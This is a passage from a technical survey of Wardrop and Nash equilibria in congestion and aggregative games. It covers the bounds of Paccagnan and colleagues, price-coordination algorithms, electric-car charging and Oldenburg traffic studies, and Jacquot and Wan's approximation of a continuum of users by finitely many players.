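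This can happen even if all demands grow in proportion. With demands of 60, 6 and 30 in the same order, the trip from $b$ to $c$ costs 24. Doubling all three lowers it to 18. The only part of the simple picture that still holds on every network with separable, nondecreasing costs is that raising the demand of one origin–destination pair, with the others unchanged, never lowers that pair's own cost. Fisk and Pallottino later showed that such paradoxes could arise in Winnipeg.

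For one origin and one destination, the results are:

| Property of parallel links | Networks that keep it |
| --- | --- |
| No Braess's paradox, identical users | exactly the series-parallel networks |
| No Braess's paradox, users with different cost functions | exactly those with linearly independent routes |
| Unique equilibrium costs, users with different cost functions | exactly the nearly parallel networks, alone or joined end to end |
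| Unique Nash equilibrium, splittable players with different cost functions | exactly the nearly parallel networks, alone or joined end to end |
| Merging users never raises total cost above the Wardrop level, convex costs | all series-parallel networks, perhaps others |
| Loads never fall as demand rises, identical users | exactly the series-parallel networks |

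## 2010 to 2017: Wardrop equilibrium in aggregative games with finitely many players

An *aggregative game* is a game in which each player's cost depends only on the player's own action and on the sum or average of all actions. The atomic splittable game is aggregative because a player, such as a haulage firm splitting its traffic over a network, is affected by the others only through the total load on each link. The definition does not require separable costs, so the cost of a link could depend on the totals on every link. Many economic models also fit, such as those of firms whose selling price depends on their combined output.

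### The idea in economics

In *Aggregate comparative statics*, Acemoglu and Jensen (2013) trace the first systematic study of aggregative games to the German economist Reinhard Selten in 1970. Selten asked what each player would do if the total of all actions, including the player's own, were some number $Q$. At equilibrium, these actions add up to $Q$. For example, suppose two players each send half of a total demand of 1 over the two links with costs 1 and $x$. If the total on the congestible link is $Q$, a player's marginal costs on the two links are equal when the player puts $1-Q$ on that link. The two players' amounts add up to $Q$ when $2(1-Q) = Q$, which gives $Q = 2/3$. Finding $Q$ determines every player's action, just as finding the common cost $L$ determines the flows on parallel links.

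Corchón (1993), in *Comparative Statics for Market Games*, assumed that each player does less when the others together do more. Corchón's conditions guaranteed a single equilibrium. The journal version, published a year later, changed "market games" in the title to "aggregative games". Jensen (2010), in *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials*, proved that an equilibrium in which no player randomises exists even if costs are not convex. The proof covers a wider class of aggregates, including combinations of the mean and variance of all actions.

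Acemoglu and Jensen then studied how equilibria respond to changes. If players do less when the others do more, a change that makes one player want to do more raises that player's action and lowers the others' total. In the two-player example, suppose the constant link's cost rises from 1 to 1.1 for one player only. That player's load on the congestible link rises from 0.333 to 0.4, the other player's falls from 0.333 to 0.3, and the total rises to 0.7.

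These proofs use only the order of actions, meaning which of two actions is larger, so they work for indivisible actions and need neither convexity nor derivatives. But Acemoglu and Jensen's framework requires the aggregate to be a single number. A road network has one total for each link, and moving traffic between links makes the list of totals neither larger nor smaller. Methods based on monotonicity can handle such lists. They require convex costs and divisible actions, but they also provide algorithms for finding equilibria and distances between them.

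### Players who overlook their own effect

Engineers at ETH Zurich used monotonicity to compare two kinds of equilibrium in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017). There are $M$ players. Player $i$ chooses a vector $x^i$ from a closed, convex set and has cost $J_i(x^i, \sigma)$, where

$$\sigma(x) = \frac1M \sum_{j=1}^M x^j$$

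is the average action. In a road model, $\sigma_a$ is the load on link $a$ per player. Since costs depend on the load per player, the model assumes that roads get wider in proportion as more players join.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another action $y^i$ when the player accounts for the resulting change in the average:

$$J_i\big(x^i, \sigma(x)\big) \le J_i\Big(y^i,\; \sigma(x) + \tfrac1M (y^i - x^i)\Big).$$

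In a Wardrop equilibrium, no player can gain if the average stays as it is:

$$J_i\big(x^i, \sigma(x)\big) \le J_i\big(y^i, \sigma(x)\big).$$

This gives "Wardrop equilibrium" a second meaning. Wardrop's users take the loads as given because they cannot change them, whereas these players take the average as given even though they can change it. On the links with costs 1 and $\sigma$, suppose each of $M$ players has one unit of traffic and puts $x^i$ of it on the congestible link, at a cost of $(1-x^i) + x^i\sigma$. In a Wardrop equilibrium, every player puts everything on that link, whatever $M$ is. Even a lone player would do so, at a cost of 1, although splitting the traffic evenly would cost only 3/4. In the Nash equilibrium, each player puts the familiar load of $M/(M+1)$ on that link.

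Earlier work on charging electric cars had found such states by algorithm but treated them only as approximate Nash equilibria. Paccagnan and colleagues define them as equilibria in their own right and describe each kind by its own operator, which lists the slopes of all the players' costs. The Nash operator $F_N$ differentiates $J_i(x^i, \sigma(x))$ with respect to $x^i$ in both places where it appears. The Wardrop operator $F_W$ holds $\sigma$ fixed. If player $i$ has a private cost $v_i(x^i)$ and also pays a price $p_a(\sigma_a)$ for each unit on link $a$, the entries for player $i$ and link $a$ are

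$$F_W:\;\; \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x^i_a} + p_a(\sigma_a), \qquad\qquad F_N:\;\; \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x^i_a} + p_a(\sigma_a) + \frac1M\,x^i_a\,p_a'(\sigma_a).$$

The last term of $F_N$ is the extra delay to the player's own traffic. With convex costs, the solutions of the variational inequality

$$F(x)\cdot(y - x) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all feasible } y$$

are exactly the Nash equilibria if $F = F_N$ and the Wardrop equilibria if $F = F_W$, as long as the players' options do not depend on one another.

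Leaving out the last term makes the mathematics easier. With separable prices, $F_W$ is the slope of

$$\sum_i v_i(x^i) + M\sum_a \int_0^{\sigma_a} p_a(z)\,dz,$$

which is the Beckmann potential with private costs added. It is convex if the private costs are convex and prices never decrease. $F_N$ usually has no potential, and it may not be monotone even when $F_W$ is. An engineer may therefore compute the Wardrop equilibrium in place of the Nash equilibrium, and then needs to know how large the error can be.

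### How much a player could gain

Two constants settle how much a player can gain by leaving a Wardrop equilibrium. Let $R$ be the greatest length $\|y\|$ of any action open to any player. Let $L$ limit how strongly the average affects anyone's cost, so that

$$|J_i(x^i, z) - J_i(x^i, z')| \le L\,\|z - z'\|$$

for every player. Neither constant may grow with $M$.

Suppose player $i$ leaves a Wardrop equilibrium for another action $y^i$. If the average stayed fixed, the player would gain nothing. In fact the average moves by $\|y^i - x^i\|/M$, which is at most $2R/M$, and this changes the player's cost by at most $L$ times as much. So no player can gain more than

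$$\varepsilon = \frac{2RL}{M},$$

and every Wardrop equilibrium is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by acting alone. On the links with costs 1 and $\sigma$, both $R$ and $L$ are 1, so the bound is $2/M$. As in the earlier calculation for these links, a player can in fact gain at most $1/(4M)$, an eighth of the bound.

### How far apart the two equilibria are

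A small possible gain does not imply that the players act almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, because a player may be nearly indifferent between very different actions. To bound the difference in actions, suppose that one of the two operators is strongly monotone with constant $\alpha > 0$:

$$\big(F(x) - F(y)\big)\cdot(x-y) \ge \alpha\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

Then a Nash equilibrium $x_N$ and a Wardrop equilibrium $x_W$ satisfy

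$$\|x_N - x_W\| \le \frac{L}{\alpha\sqrt M}.$$

The proof first compares the operators at the same profile $x$. For each player they differ by $1/M$ times the slope of $J_i$ with respect to the average. That slope has length at most $L$, so the squared difference is at most $L^2/M^2$ per player and $L^2/M$ in all. Therefore

$$\|F_N(x) - F_W(x)\| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt M}.$$

Now take $F_N$ to be the strongly monotone operator. Since $x_N$ and $x_W$ solve their own variational inequalities,

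$$F_N(x_N)\cdot(x_N - x_W) \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_W(x_W)\cdot(x_N - x_W) \ge 0 .$$

It follows that

$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha\,\|x_N - x_W\|^2 &\le \big(F_N(x_N) - F_N(x_W)\big)\cdot(x_N - x_W)\\
&\le \big(F_W(x_W) - F_N(x_W)\big)\cdot(x_N - x_W)\\
&\le \frac{L}{\sqrt M}\,\|x_N - x_W\| .
\end{aligned}$$

Dividing by $\alpha\|x_N - x_W\|$ proves the bound. If $F_W$ is the strongly monotone operator, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

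The square of the distance on the left is the sum of all $M$ players' squared changes. A typical player's action therefore changes by at most about $L/(\alpha M)$, and so does the average action.

For example, suppose each player also incurs a private cost of $\tfrac12 (x^i)^2$ on the congestible link. Then $L = 1$, and $F_W$ is strongly monotone with $\alpha = 1$. Each player puts 1/2 on that link in the Wardrop equilibrium and $M/(2M+1)$ in the Nash equilibrium. With 100 players, the loads are 0.5 and about 0.4975. The distance between the profiles is 0.025, and the bound is 0.1.

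The bound shrinks only if $\alpha$ does not fall too fast as $M$ grows. Without private costs, $\alpha$ can be as small as $1/M$, and then the bound grows like $\sqrt M$. The actual distance can also grow at this rate. Suppose there are two identical links, and the cost of each equals its load divided by the number of players. In the only Nash equilibrium, every player splits evenly between the links, but in one Wardrop equilibrium, half the players use only the first link and half use only the second. The distance between these equilibria is $\sqrt{M/2}$.

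The average load on each link is the same in both equilibria, however, and a third bound covers such cases. Suppose there are no private costs and the price map $p$ is strongly monotone with constant $\alpha_p$. Then

$$\|\sigma(x_N) - \sigma(x_W)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2RL}{\alpha_p M}} .$$

The square root arises because strong monotonicity limits the squared gap between the averages to $2RL/(\alpha_p M)$. On the links with costs 1 and $\sigma$, the bound is $\sqrt{2/M}$, while the true gap is only $1/(M+1)$. Haurie and Marcotte's 1985 argument gives a similar bound for routing with identical copies of the players, and Paccagnan and colleagues extend it to populations where each new player may be different. Paccagnan (2018) developed a distance bound of this kind in *Distributed control and game design* while looking for conditions under which all Nash equilibria are efficient.

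### Limits that players share

A *coupling constraint* limits the total of all actions. A transformer can supply only a limited number of cars at once, and a city may cap the traffic on a street to reduce noise. Each player's allowed actions then depend on what the others do.

Suppose firms A and B have one unit of traffic each. The congestible link costs $\sigma$, the load per firm, and the authorities allow at most one unit on it in total. The other link is a detour that costs A 1 per unit and B 2 per unit. When the congestible link is full, it costs 1/2, so both firms want more of it. Neither can take more without breaking the limit, and neither wants less. Every way of dividing the permitted unit is therefore a Wardrop equilibrium:

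| A's load on the capped link | B's load on the capped link | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Only the equilibrium in the top row solves the variational inequality when $y$ ranges over all profiles that respect the limit. This is the *variational Wardrop equilibrium*. The other equilibria fail because $y$ can change the firms' loads together, with A giving up some capacity on the link and B taking it.

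A common price selects the same equilibrium. We can replace the limit with a charge $\lambda$ per unit on the congestible link, which is the same for both firms and must be zero if the link has spare capacity. If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, both firms want the whole link, which exceeds the limit. If $\lambda$ is between 1/2 and 3/2, A prefers the detour and B still uses the link. Rosen showed in 1965 that other equilibria correspond to different prices for different players. For example, to give A the whole link, B's price would have to be at least three times A's.

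Paccagnan and colleagues describe the variational equilibrium as an equal split of the burden. It is equal only in the price per unit, since A gets none of the link. (With a continuum of players, no single player can break the limit, so the definition of equilibrium needs more care.)

In this example, any price from 1/2 to 3/2 works. If the authorities raise the limit to 1.5 units, B uses the link for all its traffic and A for half. Because A divides its traffic, its two options must cost the same, so the price must be 1/4. Paccagnan and colleagues prove a similar result for car charging, where owners may want to know that the price is not arbitrary. The prices at the Nash equilibrium are unique if at least one car charges at a rate strictly between its minimum and maximum in every hour when the limit binds and in at least one other hour.

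### Finding the equilibrium by announcing prices

To compute the equilibrium centrally, someone would have to know every player's costs and options. Paccagnan and colleagues' two-level algorithm needs only a coordinator who can observe the average and the use of the shared resource:

1. The coordinator announces a price $\lambda$ for the shared resource and a guess $z$ at the average action.
2. Each player finds the action that would be cheapest if the average were $z$. The coordinator moves the guess part of the way towards the average of these replies, by a fraction $1/h$ in round $h$. This step repeats until the guess and the average reply agree.
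3. The coordinator raises the price if the players exceed the limit, or lowers it, though never below zero, if there is room. The process then returns to step 2.

For the earlier players with a private cost of $\tfrac12(x^i)^2$, the best reply to $z$ and $\lambda$ is $1 - z - \lambda$. If the price is zero, everyone replies 1 to a guess of 0 and 0 to a guess of 1. A coordinator who started at 0 and adopted each reply as the next guess would therefore alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Under the averaging rule, the guess moves from 0 to 1 in the first round and halfway back in the second, then stays at 1/2, which is the Wardrop equilibrium.

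Now suppose the average load may not exceed 0.3, and the coordinator raises the price each time by the excess. The prices are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. The corresponding average loads are 0.5, 0.4, 0.35, 0.325 and so on, approaching 0.3.

The algorithm converges to the variational Wardrop equilibrium if $F_W$ is strongly monotone, the price steps are small enough and the players' replies to the guess satisfy a regularity condition. This condition holds, for instance, if a change in the guess never changes a player's reply by more than the guess changed. The algorithm's rate of convergence is in general an open question.

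Paccagnan and colleagues also give a one-level algorithm, in which players take only a small step in the direction that lowers their cost and the coordinator adjusts the price after every step. It finds a Nash or a Wardrop equilibrium, depending on whether the players count their own effect on the aggregate. In a test on car charging, it needed fewer updates of the players' actions than the two-level algorithm but far more updates of the price. The number of updates did not seem to grow with the population for either algorithm.

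### Hours as parallel links

In the charging game, a car needs a certain amount of energy and can draw it in any of 24 hours. Each hour acts as a parallel link. Costs are separable because the price of electricity in each hour depends only on consumption in that hour.

Separability also splits the Jacobian of the Nash operator $F_N$ into one block per hour, so one can check monotonicity one hour at a time. $F_N$ is strongly monotone if the price rises with consumption and does not curve upwards too sharply. If it curves too sharply, the one-level algorithm may fail to find a Nash equilibrium, but a related method still finds a Wardrop equilibrium. The bound on averages then limits the difference in total consumption between the two equilibria.

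Paccagnan and colleagues simulated 100 cars with different energy needs and charging times. The price was proportional to the square root of total consumption. Without a shared limit, the cars would level out consumption overnight, because cheaper hours would attract more charging. A limit of 0.55 kW per car on average became binding in the middle of the night and pushed some charging into other hours.

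### The Oldenburg study

The road study uses part of the map of Oldenburg in Germany, with 175 junctions and 213 roads. Each of 60 drivers has a random origin and destination and chooses the probability of using each road. A driver's cost is the expected travel time plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\gamma_i\|x^i - \tilde x^i\|^2$, with $\gamma_i$ between 0.5 and 3.5, for departing from a preferred route $\tilde x^i$, the quickest route on empty roads. The penalty makes $F_W$ strongly monotone, so there is only one variational Wardrop equilibrium. Without it, many different combinations of drivers' choices could produce the same load on each road.

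Travel time on a road stays constant until the load exceeds what the road can pass during the peak period, and then rises in a straight line:

$$t_a(\sigma_a) = t_a^{\text{free}} + \frac{\sigma_a - f_a h}{2 f_a} \quad\text{if } \sigma_a > f_a h .$$

Here $h$ is the length of the peak and $f_a$ is the road's capacity per driver. (Paccagnan and colleagues round off the corner so that the function has a slope everywhere.)

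Paccagnan and colleagues used the one-level algorithm to compute equilibria with and without a limit on the share of drivers using one road. Without the limit, 10 per cent of drivers used the road, and its queuing time was 7.28 minutes. When a coupling constraint allowed only 3 per cent of drivers on it, the queuing time fell to 1.42 minutes, but queues grew visibly on the alternative route.

The direction of the change is plausible, but the minutes do not fit the published settings. Each road can pass one vehicle every four seconds, or about 1,800 over the two-hour peak, so sixty drivers spread over that time would not form a queue on any road.

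The study also compared the Nash and Wardrop equilibria for different numbers of drivers and found that the distance between them followed the $1/\sqrt M$ trend. The constant in the bound is much less informative, because with the published settings the bound exceeds the largest possible distance between two profiles unless there are more than 250 drivers.

### Drivers who count their own effect

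Benenati and Grammatico (2024), in *Probabilistic Game-Theoretic Traffic Routing*, keep the Nash equilibrium and look for milder conditions under which an algorithm can find it. Their players are $N$ groups of $V$ vehicles that share an origin and a destination within each group. Each group chooses the probability that its vehicles take each road at each time step, so the model doesn't need a list of all the routes in advance. They approximate the expected travel time by the travel time at the expected load, and the error shrinks as the number of vehicles grows.

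With the fourth-power formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, the Nash operator can fail to be monotone with six or more groups, when one group has a road to itself and there is no other traffic. For $N$ groups of $V$ vehicles each, Benenati and Grammatico prove that the operator is monotone if at least $V/2$ vehicles outside the game use each road. The previous condition required $3NV/8$. For eight groups of 100 vehicles, the requirement falls from 300 outside vehicles per road to 50. The Wardrop operator is monotone whenever costs are separable and nondecreasing, even with no outside vehicles.

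Benenati and Grammatico also prove that their game has a potential only if every road's travel time is a straight-line function of its load. In that case, vehicles can recompute their routes as they travel, looking only a few steps ahead. In 100 random trials on a network with 12 junctions and 27 roads, the equilibrium spread traffic more evenly than sending every vehicle along the route that would be quickest on empty roads. This is a weak baseline because it ignores congestion.

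### Uncertain limits and no coordinator

In *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) do without the coordinator and allow uncertainty about the shared limit. The players' costs are known. The limit has the form

$$\sum_i \rho_i\cdot x^i \le b,$$

where each list of coefficients $\rho_i$ may be anything that satisfies certain linear inequalities, $D_i\rho_i \le d_i$. The players must respect the limit for every possible value of the coefficients.

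This amounts to infinitely many constraints, but linear-programming duality reduces them to finitely many, because the largest possible value of $\rho_i\cdot x^i$ equals the smallest value of $d_i\cdot\gamma_i$ over nonnegative vectors $\gamma_i$ with $D_i^{\mathsf T}\gamma_i = x^i$. Each player therefore chooses $\gamma_i$ along with $x^i$, and the shared limit becomes $\sum_i d_i\cdot\gamma_i \le b$.

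Each player keeps an estimate of the average action and exchanges information only with neighbours in a communication network. In every round, a player takes a weighted average of the neighbours' estimates and adds the change in the player's own action. The mean of all the estimates therefore always equals the true average, and the exchanges bring the estimates closer together. Players also compare prices with their neighbours until they agree on a common one. Peng and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the step size is small enough.

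Peng and colleagues tested their method on electric-car charging, with a separate range for each coefficient. Since charging rates cannot be negative, the worst case is every coefficient at the top of its range. They report that their method does better than fixing the coefficients at those values, but both approaches should impose the same limit. The method is more useful when the coefficients cannot all be high at once.

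Peng and colleagues also show that no player can gain more than

$$\varepsilon = 2R^2 L_q\left(\sqrt{\frac{2L_q}{N(\alpha+\beta)}} + \frac1N\right)$$

by leaving the equilibrium. Here $N$ is the number of players, $L_q$ limits how fast the price changes with the average, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly the private costs and the price curb changes in action. The 2017 argument gives a better bound. It works for any coupling constraint, including one that must hold in every case, and since $L = RL_q$ here, it yields $2R^2L_q/N$ without the square-root term. For ten million cars, the possible gain is then of order one in ten million, compared with about one in three thousand.

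## 2018: from Nash to Wardrop on parallel links when every user differs

In the convergence proofs of the 1980s and their successors, players became smaller, but users travelling between the same two places still had the same options and costs. Electricity customers differ in what they need to run, such as a car charger or only a dishwasher, and in when they usually run it. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, proved that Nash equilibria approach a Wardrop equilibrium even if no two users are alike, and bounded the remaining distance. Paulin Jacquot worked at the French electricity company EDF, and Cheng Wan had written the earlier paper on coalitions.

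Jacquot and Wan's aim was partly computational. When every user differs, the variational inequality for a Wardrop equilibrium has infinitely many unknowns and is hard to solve directly. They therefore approximate the continuum of users with a game that has finitely many players, and bound the error. This game has finitely many unknowns, so standard algorithms can solve it. Paccagnan and colleagues had compared two kinds of equilibrium within one finite game, whereas Jacquot and Wan study the Wardrop equilibrium of a game with a continuum of users.

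### A continuum of different users

The users are the points $\theta$ of the interval from 0 to 1. User $\theta$ chooses a list $x_\theta$ of amounts, one for each of $T$ links, from a feasible set $\mathcal X_\theta$ that is convex, closed and bounded. The total load on link $a$ is

$$X_a = \int_0^1 x_{\theta,a}\,d\theta ,$$

and the user's cost is

$$F_\theta(x_\theta, X) = \sum_a x_{\theta,a}\,c_a(X_a) - u_\theta(x_\theta).$$

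The link costs $c_a$ are separable and the same for everyone, but each user $\theta$ has its own concave utility $u_\theta$. For instance, a household that needs an amount $E_\theta$ of energy can divide it over the hours of the day, perhaps with a minimum and a maximum for each hour. If it prefers a schedule $y_\theta$, its utility could be $-\omega_\theta\|x_\theta - y_\theta\|^2$, where $\omega_\theta$ measures how much it dislikes departing from that schedule.

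Because $u_\theta$ depends only on the user's own action, two users on the same link always suffer the same congestion. This excludes the case in which Milchtaich found several equilibria with different costs. Drivers who value their time differently still fit the model. Dividing each driver's total cost by that driver's value of an hour doesn't change the driver's choices. The delay term is then the same for everyone, and the difference between drivers appears in the toll term, which is a private cost.

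In a Wardrop equilibrium, almost every user's action minimises $F_\theta$ while $X$ stays fixed. Such an equilibrium exists by Rath's 1992 theorem. If all the utilities are strictly concave, the equilibrium is unique. If there are no utilities and the link costs are strictly increasing, only the loads are unique.

### Turning the crowd into finitely many players

Cut the population into groups, and let group $i$ contain a share $\mu_i$ of the users. Each group becomes a single player who can split traffic, with one feasible set $\mathcal X_i$ and one utility $u_i$. The finite game differs from the original in three ways, and each has a number that measures it:

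- The player counts the delay that its traffic causes within the group, which no individual user would do. This effect grows with the size of the group. Let $\mu$ be the largest $\mu_i$.
- The members had different feasible sets, and the player has only one. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between a member's set and $\mathcal X_i/\mu_i$, the player's set per member. The distance between two sets here is the Hausdorff distance, meaning the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set.
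- The members also had different utilities. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the slopes of a member's utility and those of the player's, again per member.

Jacquot and Wan's theorems apply to any sequence of finite games in which all three numbers shrink to zero. It is not obvious that such a sequence exists, so they give two ways to build one.

The simpler recipe works when the users' characteristics vary continuously with $\theta$, apart from a finite number of jumps. It cuts the interval into $n$ equal pieces, adds a cut at each jump, and gives each group the characteristics of the user at its midpoint, scaled up to the group's size. The other recipe is for users described by a list of parameters, such as the limits in their feasible sets and the weights in their utilities. It lays a grid over the possible values and groups the users who fall in the same cell. This needs no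 ordering of the users, but with ten steps per parameter, six parameters give up to a million players. If many users have the same parameters, a finer grid can't separate them, so their group has to be divided arbitrarily.

Grouping can also work in the other direction, starting from a finite game with too many players to solve. *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria in Large Aggregative Games With Coupling Constraints* replaces each group of players with a population of small users. The Wardrop equilibrium of this smaller problem approximates the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

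### Why the loads converge

The first theorem concerns users without utilities. Write $\hat X$ for the loads at a Nash equilibrium of the finite game and $X^*$ for the loads at a Wardrop equilibrium of the continuum. Then

$$\|\hat X - X^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c_0}\Big( B\,\delta + C\,(R+1)^2\,\mu \Big).$$

The constants describe the original game and do not depend on the grouping:

| Constant | Meaning |
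| --- | --- |
| $c_0$ | the smallest slope of any link cost, which must be positive |
| $C$ | the largest slope of any link cost |
| $B$ | the greatest length of the list of link costs, over all loads that can arise |
| $R$ | the greatest length of any action open to any user |

The link costs must also be convex, which ensures that the finite game has an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that $\delta$ is at most 1, and the 1 in $R+1$ is needed because a group's action per member can be slightly longer than any member's action.

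The proof compares two variational inequalities, as Haurie and Marcotte's did, but now the feasible sets do not quite match. Start with the Wardrop equilibrium. At the costs $c(X^*)$, no feasible total has a lower bill than $X^*$. The Nash loads $\hat X$ may not be feasible for the crowd, but they are within $\delta$ of a total that is. Moving a distance $\delta$ changes the bill by at most $B\delta$, so

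$$c(X^*)\cdot(X^* - \hat X) \le B\,\delta .$$

Next take the finite game. Let $\hat x_i$ be player $i$'s equilibrium action, and let $y_i$ be the feasible action closest to what the members of group $i$ do, taken together, in the Wardrop equilibrium. The player does not gain by moving towards $y_i$, so

$$\sum_a \Big( c_a(\hat X_a) + \hat x_{i,a}\,c_a'(\hat X_a) \Big)\,(y_{i,a} - \hat x_{i,a}) \ge 0 .$$

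The proof first uses separability here. More traffic on link $a$ raises only the cost of link $a$, so the player's effect on its own costs is a single term per link, $\hat x_{i,a}c_a'$.

These terms are small. Player $i$'s action has length at most $\mu_i(R+1)$, and the change $y_i - \hat x_i$ has at most twice that length, so the player's own effect adds at most $2C(R+1)^2\mu_i^2$ to the sum. The shares $\mu_i$ add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most $\mu$. The actions $y_i$ together are within $\delta$ of $X^*$. Adding up over the players therefore gives

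$$c(\hat X)\cdot(\hat X - X^*) \le B\,\delta + 2C(R+1)^2\mu .$$

Now add the two results:

$$\big(c(\hat X) - c(X^*)\big)\cdot(\hat X - X^*) \le 2B\,\delta + 2C(R+1)^2\mu .$$

This step uses separability again. Each cost depends on one load and rises at a rate of at least $c_0$, so the costs are strongly monotone and the left side is at least $c_0\|\hat X - X^*\|^2$. Dividing by $c_0$ completes the proof.

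The argument works for any sequence of Nash equilibria, so the finite game need not have a unique equilibrium. This matters because Jacquot and Wan knew of neither a proof of uniqueness nor a counterexample for players with arbitrary convex feasible sets.

The requirement that $c_0$ be positive is restrictive. The US Bureau of Public Roads formula has zero slope on an empty link, and one of Pigou's two links has a constant cost. The proof still works for Pigou's links with $c_0 = 1/2$ if demand is fixed. Any traffic that leaves one link must then join the other, so $\hat X$ and $X^*$ differ by the same amount $h$ on each link, and the product on the left is $h^2$, half the squared distance.

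### When individual choices converge too

The earlier example of two identical links showed that very different individual choices can produce the same loads. So without utilities, the choices in the finite game need not approach those in a given Wardrop equilibrium.

The second theorem rules this out by assuming that the utilities are uniformly strongly concave, meaning that there is one number $\alpha > 0$ such that

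$$\big(\nabla u_\theta(x) - \nabla u_\theta(y)\big)\cdot(x-y) \le -\alpha\,\|x-y\|^2$$

for every user and all actions $x$ and $y$. Give each member of group $i$ an equal part of the player's action, $\hat x_\theta = \hat x_i/\mu_i$. Then

$$\int_0^1 \|\hat x_\theta - x^*_\theta\|^2\,d\theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big( (B+\Gamma)\,\delta + C\,(R+1)^2\,\mu + R\,\eta \Big),$$

where $\Gamma$ limits the slopes of the utilities. (The printed formula lacks an opening bracket, so only the first term appears to be divided by $\alpha$. The proof divides all three.)

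The link costs now only have to increase. They don't need a positive minimum slope, because the utilities provide the strong monotonicity. The bound grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, which fits the example of the two identical links.

The proof says slightly more than the theorem. Before the last step, Jacquot and Wan have an upper bound on the sum

$$\alpha\int_0^1 \|\hat x_\theta - x^*_\theta\|^2\,d\theta + c_0\,\|\hat X - X^*\|^2 ,$$

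and they then drop the second term. Keeping it shows that the loads converge whenever $c_0$ is positive and the utilities are concave, strongly or not. So the drivers who differ only in how they weigh a toll against time are covered as far as the loads are concerned, although their utilities are straight lines.

Strong concavity also makes it reasonable to treat a group as one player. Jacquot and Wan show that two users with similar feasible sets and similar utilities make similar choices in the Wardrop equilibrium. If these characteristics vary continuously at some $\theta$, so do the choices.

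### Peak and off-peak electricity

Jacquot and Wan's numerical example has two links, which are periods of the day. At loads $X_O$ and $X_P$, electricity costs $X_O$ per unit off-peak and $1 + 2X_P$ at peak times. User $\theta$ needs

$$E_\theta = \begin{cases}\sin(\pi\theta) & \theta < 0.7,\\ 0.3 & \theta \ge 0.7,\end{cases}$$

and would prefer to use all of it at peak times, so the preferred schedule is $y_\theta = (0, E_\theta)$. The weight on this preference is $\omega_\theta = \theta$.

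The paper prints the utility as $+\omega_\theta\|y_\theta - x_\theta\|^2$, but the plus sign must be a mistake for the minus sign in the general form of this utility earlier in the paper. A plus sign would reward users for departing from the schedule they prefer. Everyone would then use electricity only off-peak, when the price is about 0.6 rather than 1, but the paper's graph shows plenty of consumption at peak times.

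We can then solve for the Wardrop equilibrium almost by hand. If user $\theta$ moves an amount $o$ to the off-peak period, both entries of $x_\theta$ are $o$ away from the preferred schedule, so the penalty is $2\theta o^2$. Write $g = 1 + 2X_P - X_O$ for the price gap. Moving a little more saves $g$ per unit and adds $4\theta o$ to the penalty, so the best choice is

$$o_\theta = \min\Big(E_\theta,\; \frac{g}{4\theta}\Big).$$

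As with the common cost $L$ on Wardrop's parallel routes, one number determines what everyone does. Total demand is about 0.595, and $g$ has to agree with the loads it produces. This happens at $g \approx 0.947$, with an off-peak load of 0.415 and a peak load of 0.181. The users behave as follows:

| Users | Energy used off-peak |
| --- | --- |
| $\theta$ below 0.296 | all of it |
| 0.296 to 0.7 | $0.237/\theta$ |
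| 0.7 to 0.789 | all of it |
| above 0.789 | $0.237/\theta$ |

A user's consumption at peak times drops abruptly from 0.47 to zero at $\theta = 0.7$. This is the only jump in the users' choices, and it comes from the jump in demand.

For the finite games, Jacquot and Wan divide the population into 5, 20, 40 and 100 groups. They let the players take turns choosing their best reply until each player's optimality conditions hold to within 0.001. They present the results as graphs, which approach the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. If each group has the characteristics of its midpoint user, the loads come to:

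| Players | Total demand | Off-peak load | Peak load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.544 | 0.401 | 0.142 |
| 6 (with an extra cut at 0.7) | 0.603 | 0.423 | 0.180 |
| 20 | 0.596 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| 40 | 0.596 | 0.415 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 0.595 | 0.415 | 0.181 |
| Continuum | 0.595 | 0.415 | 0.181 |

Most of the error with five players comes from the feasible sets. The fourth group runs from 0.6 to 0.8, across the jump in demand at 0.7, and its midpoint user needs only 0.3, so total demand is 9 per cent too low. Adding a cut at the jump, as the recipe requires, removes most of the error in the peak load. The other divisions already have a cut there.

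The theoretical bound is much larger than the true error, which is below 0.001 with 100 players. In this example $c_0 = 1$, $C = 2$ and $R = 1$, so the term for group size alone allows an error of 0.4 in the loads, when total demand is 0.6. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take 160,000 players. One reason is that the theorem bounds the square of the error, so the guaranteed error is inversely proportional only to the square root of the group size. In the example, the true error is roughly inversely proportional to the group size.

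The second theorem, as stated, also does not apply to the example meant to illustrate it. The theorem requires a single strong concavity constant $\alpha > 0$ that works for all users, but the utility $-\theta\|y_\theta - x_\theta\|^2$ is strongly concave with constant $2\theta$, which vanishes at $\theta = 0$.

The damage is easy to repair. The loads converge in any case, since $c_0$ is positive. For the individual choices, let $Q$ be the expression in the large brackets of the second theorem. The proof still shows that

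$$\int_0^1 2\theta\,\|\hat x_\theta - x^*_\theta\|^2\,d\theta \le 2Q .$$

Users with $\theta$ above some small $\varepsilon$ therefore contribute at most $Q/\varepsilon$ to the integral without the weight $2\theta$. The other users make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population and their choices are bounded, so they contribute at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = \sqrt Q$, both contributions tend to zero as $Q$ does. The individual choices therefore converge, but with a weaker bound on the speed.

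### Is separability lost on other networks?

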